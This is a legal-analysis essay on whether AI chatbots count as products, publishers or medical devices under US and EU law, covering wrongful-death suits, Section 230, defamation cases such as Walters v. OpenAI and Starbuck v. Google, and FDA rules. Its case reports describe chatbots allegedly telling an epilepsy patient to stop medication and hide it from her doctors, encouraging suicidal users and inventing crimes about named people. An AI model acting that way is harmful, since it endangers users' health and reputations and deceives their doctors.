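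The change of title replaced the name of an injury with the name of a legal category. The plaintiffs' lawyers, rather than the court, had chosen that category months earlier, along with the rules that come with it. The petition had already described the suits as "eight product liability cases".

### Product or service

OpenAI has not accepted that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict liability applies only to products, whereas a service provider, such as an accountant, is normally liable only for carelessness.

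The argument that ChatGPT is a service is reasonable. It runs on remote computers, many people pay for it by subscription, and it gives each user something different. Even the amended complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), which calls GPT-4o a defective product, describes ChatGPT Plus as a "subscription service". But an accountant works for one client at a time. OpenAI is much more like a carmaker in that it designs a model and distributes it to a vast public (the coordination petition cites more than 700 million users a week), none of whom has any say in how it works.

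California has a precedent in OpenAI's favor. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Superior Court of California held that social media platforms are not products under product liability law. Later that year, a federal court in California considered separately whether each feature the plaintiffs had challenged was a product, rather than whether the whole platform was. That approach would suit the Raines, who complain about particular features.

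National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) overstates the effect of a ruling that ChatGPT is a service when it predicts that the ruling would be "dispositive". Kuhl rejected the product claims but let the negligence claim proceed, and in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes this but argues that the state should treat platform features as products anyway. The Raines have pleaded negligence too. If the court calls ChatGPT a service, they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and they will lose the California rule that makes a company justify its design. This could defeat their case, but the court would still consider the same death and the same features.

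Negligence claims have their own difficulty because the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care. Gamblers' suits against the betting company DraftKings show how uncertain that duty is for an app. A federal judge in Philadelphia, Joseph Leeson, dismissed one such suit in March 2026. *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules* (Times Observer, 2026) reports that he found no duty to design the app to prevent compulsive gambling and left it to the state legislature to create one. He also ruled that the app, its loyalty program and its promotions were not a single product. In Illinois, DraftKings asked for an immediate appeal on whether a mobile app can be a product, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused in *Beyer v. DraftKings* (2026).

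Whether ChatGPT is a product was still undecided in late May 2026, when the National Law Review listed it as an open issue. Murphy's order had suspended challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. Plaintiffs have continued to plead both strict liability and negligence, as in Tech Justice Law Project's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a June complaint over the death of Alice Carrier.

If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a product, a plaintiff would still have to prove a design defect, usually by showing what the maker should have done differently. This is difficult because no programmer chose the words a chatbot produced. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on why a model makes the choices it does: "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level". But programmers do write age checks, memory settings and limits on conversation length. Engineers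 can also run two versions of a model on the same conversations and count the dangerous replies without knowing why either version produced them.

### Settling the question by statute

A legislature can settle whether software is a product by defining it as one. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The bill, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Its unusually broad definition of harm includes physical injury, property damage, mental anguish, emotional distress, injury to reputation and some distortions of a person's behavior. It could therefore cover a false statement about a named person, which has traditionally fallen outside product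 liability.

The European Union has already passed Directive 2024/2853, which replaces its product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies only to products put on the market after that date, so it would not have covered Setzer's and Raine's earlier conversations. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, which rules out OpenAI's argument. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take account of foreseeable use and of the product's ability to keep learning. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either once the claimant has shown that it is likely, which would help in the situation Amodei describes.

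People can claim compensation under the directive for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". They can also claim for damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not for an invasion of privacy alone. A user whose chatbot collected intimate details would therefore have to rely on data protection law.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, which could matter a great deal for medical advice. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gave the same advice would cite that case. The injured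 user could answer that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the chatbot's software generates it, so bad advice is a malfunction. The dispute is again about Conway's distinction between design and ideas, which the directive does not settle.

### Dependence without physical injury

Emotional dependence best shows the limits of the product frame, because the user may never suffer a physical injury. The closest American ruling, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, concerns gambling. Three New Yorkers alleged that DraftKings's betting app was a defective product that had addicted them. One of them, Edward Mendez, had become suicidal and lost his home and family. Judge Denise Cote dismissed the case on December 11, 2025. Kilpatrick's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims* explains that she called mental illness and distress "real and severe" but found no authority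 that product liability covers them without physical injury or property damage. None of New York's three narrow exceptions applied.

This is close to the best kind of evidence that a legal category matters, since the judge accepted that the harm was real but had no remedy to give. But Cote said that "general tort law" offered no remedy either, so the plaintiffs would have done no better by calling the app a service. They lost because of the type of injury. When she dismissed their claim for gross negligence, Cote also remarked that New York had chosen to legalize online gambling. A chatbot company could not point to a similar decision.

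If a court applied the ruling to chatbots, a New Yorker who gave up friends and work for a companion chatbot and became depressed would have no product claim. The features that the Raines blame for a death could have caused this harm too, but the company would be liable for them only when dependence ended in physical injury. It would therefore have a reason to prevent suicides but very little reason to make the chatbot less absorbing for other users.

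Such a user might turn to consumer protection law instead, but *De Leon* is discouraging there too. DraftKings employed "VIP Hosts", who sent individual gamblers offers and encouragement, in one case after a man had said he was behind on his bills. Cote held that these messages fell outside New York's consumer fraud law because they were personal and not directed at consumers at large. Everything a companion chatbot writes is personal in that sense. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2025), in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules*, called the holding "very promising" for companies that want to avoid liability for whatever their AI produces.

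New York's law on what counts as a product may still change. In July 2026 the New York Attorney General's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) urged an appeals court to accept that social media platforms can be products. Even if the court agrees, the requirement of physical injury would remain.

The three survivors' claims in the California proceeding will test whether that state's law is more generous. Its Supreme Court dropped the requirement of physical injury for some negligence claims in *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), and a delusional disorder is at least a diagnosable illness. Under the European directive, which sets roughly the same limit, a user who became clinically depressed through dependence could claim, but one who only became isolated could not. The AI LEAD Act's "emotional distress" might also cover isolation if the user could prove that the chatbot caused it.

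## The chatbot as a publisher

Product liability is hard to apply to words, as Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI showed. Under publishing law, which deals mainly with words, a person's responsibility for a statement depends on whether they wrote it, chose to print it or only passed it on.

### From newsstands to Section 230

American courts traditionally based liability for a statement on each party's role in producing or spreading it. An author is liable for what he or she writes. A publisher, such as a newspaper, selects and edits what it prints, so it is as liable for a libel in a reader's letter as the reader is. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory. The Supreme Court gave a reason for this leniency in *Smith v. California* (1959), an obscenity case, where it reasoned that a bookseller who risked punishment for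 unread books would stock only those he had read. A carrier, such as a telephone company, is hardly ever liable for what its customers say.

Early online services had no obvious place on this ladder. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued CompuServe over an alleged libel in Rumorville, a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded to the service. A federal judge in New York found that CompuServe had no more control over the newsletter than a library or newsstand would have. CompuServe was therefore a distributor, and it won because it had not known about the libel.

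*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) went the other way. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused a brokerage of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive language and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. A New York state judge held that this made it a publisher, and so responsible for the post. (The brokerage's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

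Together the rulings rewarded a service for ignoring what its users wrote. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, responded with Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. The law set a new rule rather than choosing between the newspaper and the newsstand. Under it, no online service counts as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this also ruled out liability as a distributor, so a service does not become liable by ignoring a complaint.

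### Who created the sentence

To get Section 230's protection, a company must show that it runs or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that someone else provided that information, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. The third requirement is the difficult one for a chatbot. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, so a company can lose protection even if it isn't the sole author.

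In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. It lost protection for that part of its service but kept it for a text box where users could write whatever they liked.

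Under this test, a chatbot's own sentences fit Section 230 poorly. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, the invention makes the sentence unlawful, and no user or website supplied it. Even assembling other people's facts may count as creation. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a ruling that the data broker LiveRamp was a provider of the dossiers it sold.

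Supporters of immunity can answer that a model learns from text that other people wrote, and that courts have protected search engines for rearranging such text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued and lost after a Google search result put his name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case on the same page. Supporters can also point to the user's part in the output, since someone who asks for a rhyme calling a neighbor a thief has supplied the accusation and the chatbot has only made it rhyme. Without immunity, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing real people, or only the richest might be able to afford the lawsuits.

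The reply about the user is good, but it covers only accusations that users make themselves. The search-engine comparison is weaker, because every word in O'Kroley's search result came from the page. A Munich court made this distinction in 2026 when it temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt, the summaries had tied two publishers to scams through connections that none of the linked sources made, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling. German law has no Section 230, but the court faced much the same question about authorship.

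The nearest American rulings concern advertisements. Fraudsters had used Facebook ads to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares. Their victims brought two suits, and Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on both on March 24, 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the rulings. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithm had spread the ads, and Section 230 barred their claims. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg let that case continue because, although the fraudsters had inspired the language, it was "still the creation of Meta". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call this conclusion unprecedented.

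The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had made the false statements, but Seeborg dismissed their case in June. He reasoned that this argument made the suit about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law.

Chatbot companies have been slow to invoke Section 230. Character.AI had not used it in Garcia's case, and a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that it was "probably not a valid defense". Cox, who helped write the law, thinks it does not protect AI-generated content, according to Reason. Companies may also hesitate for tactical reasons, because a company relying on Section 230 has to say the chatbot's words came from someone else, but if it also claims freedom of speech, it will want to say they reflect its own choices. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's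 recommendations were its own expression and therefore not covered by Section 230.

A Daily Journal article arguing against immunity noted that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. An appeals court may take years to settle the question. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it immunity (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). A company that loses on this point in California must therefore keep defending the case or settle.

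### The mushroom guide and the flight chart

If Section 230 does not apply, a user who acted on a chatbot's bad advice still needs a legal claim. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the main obstacle. Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a defective product because its descriptions of the deadliest species were misleading.

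The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a book's paper and print are a product but its ideas and expression are not, and that strict liability for ideas could frighten people out of writing about anything risky. The court also found that Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the guide, had no duty to check it. The European court in *Krone-Verlag*, the horseradish case, reached a similar result thirty years later.

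Earlier rulings on aeronautical charts were an awkward precedent for *Winter*. Jeppesen, which turns government flight data into charts for pilots, had lost several product liability cases. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) followed an airliner crash at Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart for landing there contained two drawings that appeared to share a scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court held Jeppesen liable even though its chart accurately showed a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. The judges in *Winter* called such charts "highly technical tools" and likened them to a compass. They thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it for.

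A chatbot's answer can resemble either the chart or the book. If a user photographs a mushroom and the chatbot replies that it is safe to eat, the user relies on that answer much as a pilot relies on a chart. Winter and Zheng had to match the guide's descriptions to their mushrooms themselves, but here the chatbot has done the matching. If the user asks instead for an introduction to edible fungi, the answer is closer to the book. A court would have to classify individual answers rather than the chatbot, perhaps several in one conversation.

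An AI company could object that Jeppesen can check each chart before selling it, while nobody can check millions of chatbot answers in advance. This is a fair response to a negligence claim, but not to a strict liability claim. *Winter* also helps AI companies less than it seems to, because Putnam was publishing someone else's book. The court held that Putnam did not have to check the book's contents, but it did not address the authors' liability. A chatbot's answer has no separate author for the user to sue.

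### False statements about a named person

Publishing law is best at handling false statements about named people. To win a defamation case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to someone else, was at fault, and caused an injury. An ordinary person usually needs to prove only negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures.

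*Walters v. OpenAI* began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against Washington's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. He kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the lawsuit did not mention embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

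Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 AI-generated statements from August to October 2025, including claims that he had shot a man and had been accused of raping a minor. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that Google might have to pay for what its older chatbot, Bard, wrote about Starbuck in 2023. But in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Adams treats the Bard statements only as possible evidence of malice.

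**Publication.** Walters could point to one reader, Riehl, who had worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, given OpenAI's disclaimers and ChatGPT's warning about the link. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google objected that he was relying on the AI for its audience size while alleging that its statements about him were false, but Adams had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favor at that stage. Delaware law also does not require proof that any reader believed the statement.

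**Falsity.** Neither company defended the statements as true. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) even used the obviousness of the error as a defense, under the heading "ChatGPT Provided Riehl With Obviously Erroneous Information". This defense will get weaker as chatbots improve, because a reasonable reader has less cause to doubt a source that is usually right.

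Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing a chatbot that it knew would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that holding OpenAI liable for this would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care would be enough. It asked what a reasonable publisher would have done, and Walters offered no evidence on that. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI practically sets that industry's standard. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and could not.

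Starbuck's evidence of malice is mixed. He alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics its executives disliked. A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, and Adams accepted it only as a possibility to investigate. Starbuck's letters to Google are better evidence. Google's legal department received them on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The court has not seen the letters, but if they described the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, Starbuck may have a case. He will still have to identify those staff, because proving a company's malice requires showing that particular people there acted with malice.

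Walters admitted that he had suffered no damages, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages. Starbuck described death threats and a fear that someone would attack his family. Adams found Starbuck's allegations sufficient for now, even under the stricter state law that Google preferred.

Timing explains much of the difference in outcomes. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while Adams asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. The Georgia judge had also refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, according to the brief Walters filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). So Starbuck has got only as far as Walters had at that point. He may get further because he complained before suing and because more people seem to have read the statements.

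Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger claim than either man. It says Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it, and it puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. If the courts do not treat it as a public figure, it may need to prove only negligence. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, had found no ruling on the merits by mid-November.

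Some people have obtained a remedy without a judgment. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta and became an adviser to the company. In 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as having been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error, and he never sued. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "Brian Hood", which protected the mayor but inconvenienced anyone else with that name.

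### Whether chatbot output is speech

Treating a chatbot as a publisher can also protect the company behind it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Character.AI argued the First Amendment barred every private injury claim against it, because the claims attacked expression. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that Conway broke with a long tradition of protecting new media when she declined to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage.

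The most detailed argument for protection is the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in support of an early appeal in Garcia's case. The brief begins with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in the 1960s. If a user mentioned "my mother", ELIZA asked about other family members, but if the user mentioned "my father", it asked about him. Weizenbaum could not predict every reply, yet the replies reflected his choices. The brief argues that modern developers do something similar when they select training text, write rules for a model and tell human graders which answers to reward.

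Users express themselves too, such as when they ask for a poem or a polite email to a neighbor. They also have a right to receive information. This part of the argument is the hardest to answer because it does not require the chatbot to have rights or intentions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. Justice Brennan's concurring opinion said the Court did not need to decide whether foreign governments had a right to send it, because Americans had a right to receive it. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) combines this right with developers' editorial control and concludes that the First Amendment protects AI output.

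Garcia replied that no human being is expressing anything through the output, a point she had also illustrated with the parrot. She cited *Miles v. City of Augusta* (1983), in which a federal appeals court doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had First Amendment rights. The National Constitution Center reports that Character.AI's lawyers called the comparison misplaced. The case is a reasonable answer to the claim that the chatbot itself has rights, but it doesn't address the listeners' argument, because people who wanted to hear Blackie might have had rights of their own.

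The other reply is that a lawsuit over design does not affect speech. A group of Garcia's supporters, represented by the law clinic TLPC, stressed the flaws in the app's design in urging Conway not to dismiss the case. An age check or a limit on hours works the same way whatever the characters say. Clay Calvert of AEI, a Washington think tank, answers that the alleged harm came from words, however Garcia presented the case.

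Both sides have a point. If Character.AI's characters had talked only about chess, the missing age check might have harmed nobody. Courts can still require the check, because they are more lenient toward rules that apply regardless of a message's content than toward rules that depend on it. A duty not to flatter suicidal users is harder to defend on this ground, because checking whether a company has broken it requires reading what the chatbot wrote.

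Companies could still be liable if chatbot output were treated as speech. CDT and EFF say that chatbots may sometimes give rise to liability, and defamation law shows how a court can protect speech and still compensate its victims. They fear censorship. If output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex couples or to criticize the government. That danger is a good reason to recognize the users' right without giving companies a defense against every injury claim.

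The dispute also matters when a chatbot helps someone hurt others. A widow is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The best-known precedent on her side is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the publisher of a manual for contract killers lost its First Amendment defense. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

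### Harm to the reader alone

Defamation requires that a false statement reach someone other than the person it describes. If a chatbot falsely tells a lonely user that everyone despises him, he cannot sue for libel, because nobody else has read it. Defamation law also does not cover a companion chatbot that makes someone dependent without writing anything false about anyone.

Bad advice is false but usually harms only the person who reads it. Bowen Wan had epilepsy, and her parents allege that before she died, GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice made him delay treatment until he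 had a massive pulmonary embolism. Neither the parents nor the pastor has a libel claim, and if a court treats the advice like a book, *Winter* is also an obstacle to a product claim.

Publishers have also generally won when families blamed them for a suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old sued over Ozzy Osbourne's songs. A California appeals court ruled against them, partly because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for the general public and was not urging on any particular listener. That reasoning doesn't fit a chatbot, which answers one person at a time and adapts to what that person has just written.

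A private individual may be a closer comparison. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his suicide. The court rejected her free-speech defense. But she knew him and knew what he was about to do. Employees of an AI company normally take no part in a user's conversation, so a court could hold the company to the same standard only if its staff had learned of the danger.

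## The chatbot as a medical device

Device law is meant to stop a chatbot's bad medical advice before it reaches anyone, whereas publishing law may not help a user who has already followed it. A company may have to show that its software is safe and effective before selling it, but only if the software counts as a medical device.

### How intended use decides the category

Before 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against a dangerous medical device only after it was on sale. The agency could demand evidence about drugs in advance, so it sometimes argued that a device was a drug. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that argument for the Bacto-Unidisk, a paper disc that laboratories used to find out which antibiotic would work on a patient's infection, even though the disc never touched the patient. In the early 1970s, A.H. Robins sold a contraceptive called the Dalkon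 Shield without prior FDA review, and it caused serious infections and several deaths. Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA most of its power over devices and let it examine risky ones before sale without calling them drugs.

The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An article that affects the body in some other way can also qualify, unless it works mainly by chemical action, as a drug does. Software counts too if it has a medical purpose.

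European law uses a similar test, which *Reaching the last mile?* illustrates with two identical wooden sticks. A stick for holding a popsicle is a food accessory, but a stick for holding down a patient's tongue is a medical device. A chatbot company therefore has a good deal of control over how its software is classified. If it promises to help people manage stress, it is selling a wellness product, but if it promises to treat an anxiety disorder, it is selling a medical device, even if the conversations are much the same.

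### Risk classes and exemptions

The FDA divides devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, carry little risk, and their makers rarely need permission to sell them. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, through the 510(k) procedure. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials. If a device is new but not especially risky, its maker can request a De Novo classification, and later makers can then use that device as the comparison for their own.

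A few mental health apps have gone through this system. Rejoyn, for depression, and DaylightRx, for generalized anxiety disorder, are Class II devices. They take users through fixed lessons and exercises and use no generative AI. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) explains that makers of such apps must analyze hazards, validate the software and run well-controlled clinical trials.

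Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016. It excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excluded software that helps a doctor choose a treatment, as long as the doctor can check the reasons for its recommendation. This second exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers people with diagnosed depression a coping technique each day.

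In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software for doctors. Under some conditions, a wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the agency had not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device. The wellness category was already broad. Since 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom has used generative AI to turn readings from its over-the-counter glucose sensors into personal wellness recommendations, and it says it did not have to submit the feature for review.

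The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers certify Class I devices themselves, while an independent organization called a notified body reviews the rest. Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a mistake could seriously worsen someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

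*Reaching the last mile?* (November 2026) applies these rules to a planned chatbot for stroke survivors. Two design researchers wrote questions about how the chatbot might behave, and four legal scholars reviewed their answers over three rounds. The classifications are therefore expert opinion, not decisions by regulators.

| What the chatbot does | Likely EU status |
|---|---|
| Explains to the general public what a stroke is | Not a device |
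| Passes a patient's questionnaire answers to a doctor | Class I |
| Uses the answers to suggest a treatment to the doctor | Class IIa |
| Alerts the doctor when the answers suggest a risk of suicide | Class IIb |
| Counsels a suicidal patient without a doctor | Class III |

Small changes in wording can also matter. A chatbot that says facial drooping may be a sign of a stroke is giving general information. If it asks about a user's symptoms and tells them to seek emergency care, it may be performing triage, which is a medical function.

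These rules can discourage a company from adding a safeguard. A chatbot that responds to suicidal thoughts with a helpline number is generally not covered by the regulation, but one that automatically alerts a doctor becomes a medical device. A company that does nothing also avoids device law, though a national court may still hold it liable for ignoring a foreseeable danger.

### The FDA and generative AI

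The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health chatbots on November 6, 2025. Its chair began by excluding general-purpose AI tools and limiting the meeting to devices for diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness. The FDA had not authorized any such device that used generative AI, so the committee considered a hypothetical one, a prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression (Orrick, *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025).

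Members of the public wanted to talk about chatbots already in use. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices because many teenagers rely on them for mental health support. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher, argued that the distinction between wellness products and devices is flawed because a user with mild problems can quickly end up in a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, replied that existing rules dealt with the main risks of such products.

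Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that companies might use FDA authorization as a shield against people their chatbots had harmed. This concern is serious for Class III devices because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was defective. Clearance through the 510(k) procedure generally doesn't block these claims. If a chatbot received premarket approval, an injured user could lose the kind of product claim that the Raines are bringing against OpenAI.

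In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about medical uses of generative AI in general. It suggests rating a device's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper also suggests testing the software's competence in a way that resembles a doctor's training. Reviewers would first examine the software's medical knowledge and safety on standard tests, then check how it performs with patients. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade with other devices.

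The most important question for chatbots is which functions make generative software a device. The FDA's discussion paper sets no rules and, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, doesn't answer that question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) insists that "device" should exclude anything outside the statutory definition, which is hard to dispute but doesn't show where the boundary lies. Covington's lawyers think a formal policy could be years away. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA listed 1,614 authorizations for AI devices as of September 29, 2026, none of them for a generative AI mental health product.

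The FDA is nevertheless allowing one AI therapist to treat patients without authorization. Under a pilot program called TEMPO, companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its premarket requirements while they collect data on how well their devices work. Limbic, a London company, is using the program to offer 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by phone to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician is responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions and can take over. The pilot may be a sensible way to learn about the technology, but it relies on professional supervision and monitoring during use rather than premarket authorization, even though Limbic openly offers a medical treatment.

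### Woebot's closure

The company behind Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, sought FDA authorization the usual way. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017 to teach cognitive behavioral techniques through conversation, using replies written in advance by people. In an early trial, 70 students received either Woebot or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more among the Woebot users. In 2021, the FDA gave the company's program for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell.

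Woebot closed its app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT, a health news site, that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She added that the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models that had overtaken Woebot's technology.

Slingshot launched Ash the following month as a wellness product. Ash uses generative AI, so nobody can review all its replies in advance the way Woebot's writers could. Categorizing Ash as a wellness product let Slingshot release it without the evidence the FDA had wanted from Woebot.

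Darcy's account doesn't prove that regulation caused Woebot to close. Free general-purpose chatbots had made scripted conversation look dated, and the company might have closed anyway. But the rules do give companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A company that calls its chatbot a treatment has to pay for trials and report injuries, while a competitor can avoid both by calling a similar chatbot a wellness product.

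### The same advice from two chatbots

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her antidepressant makes her dizzy, and it replies that she can stop taking it today and the dizziness will pass. She stops abruptly, has severe withdrawal symptoms and relapses into depression.

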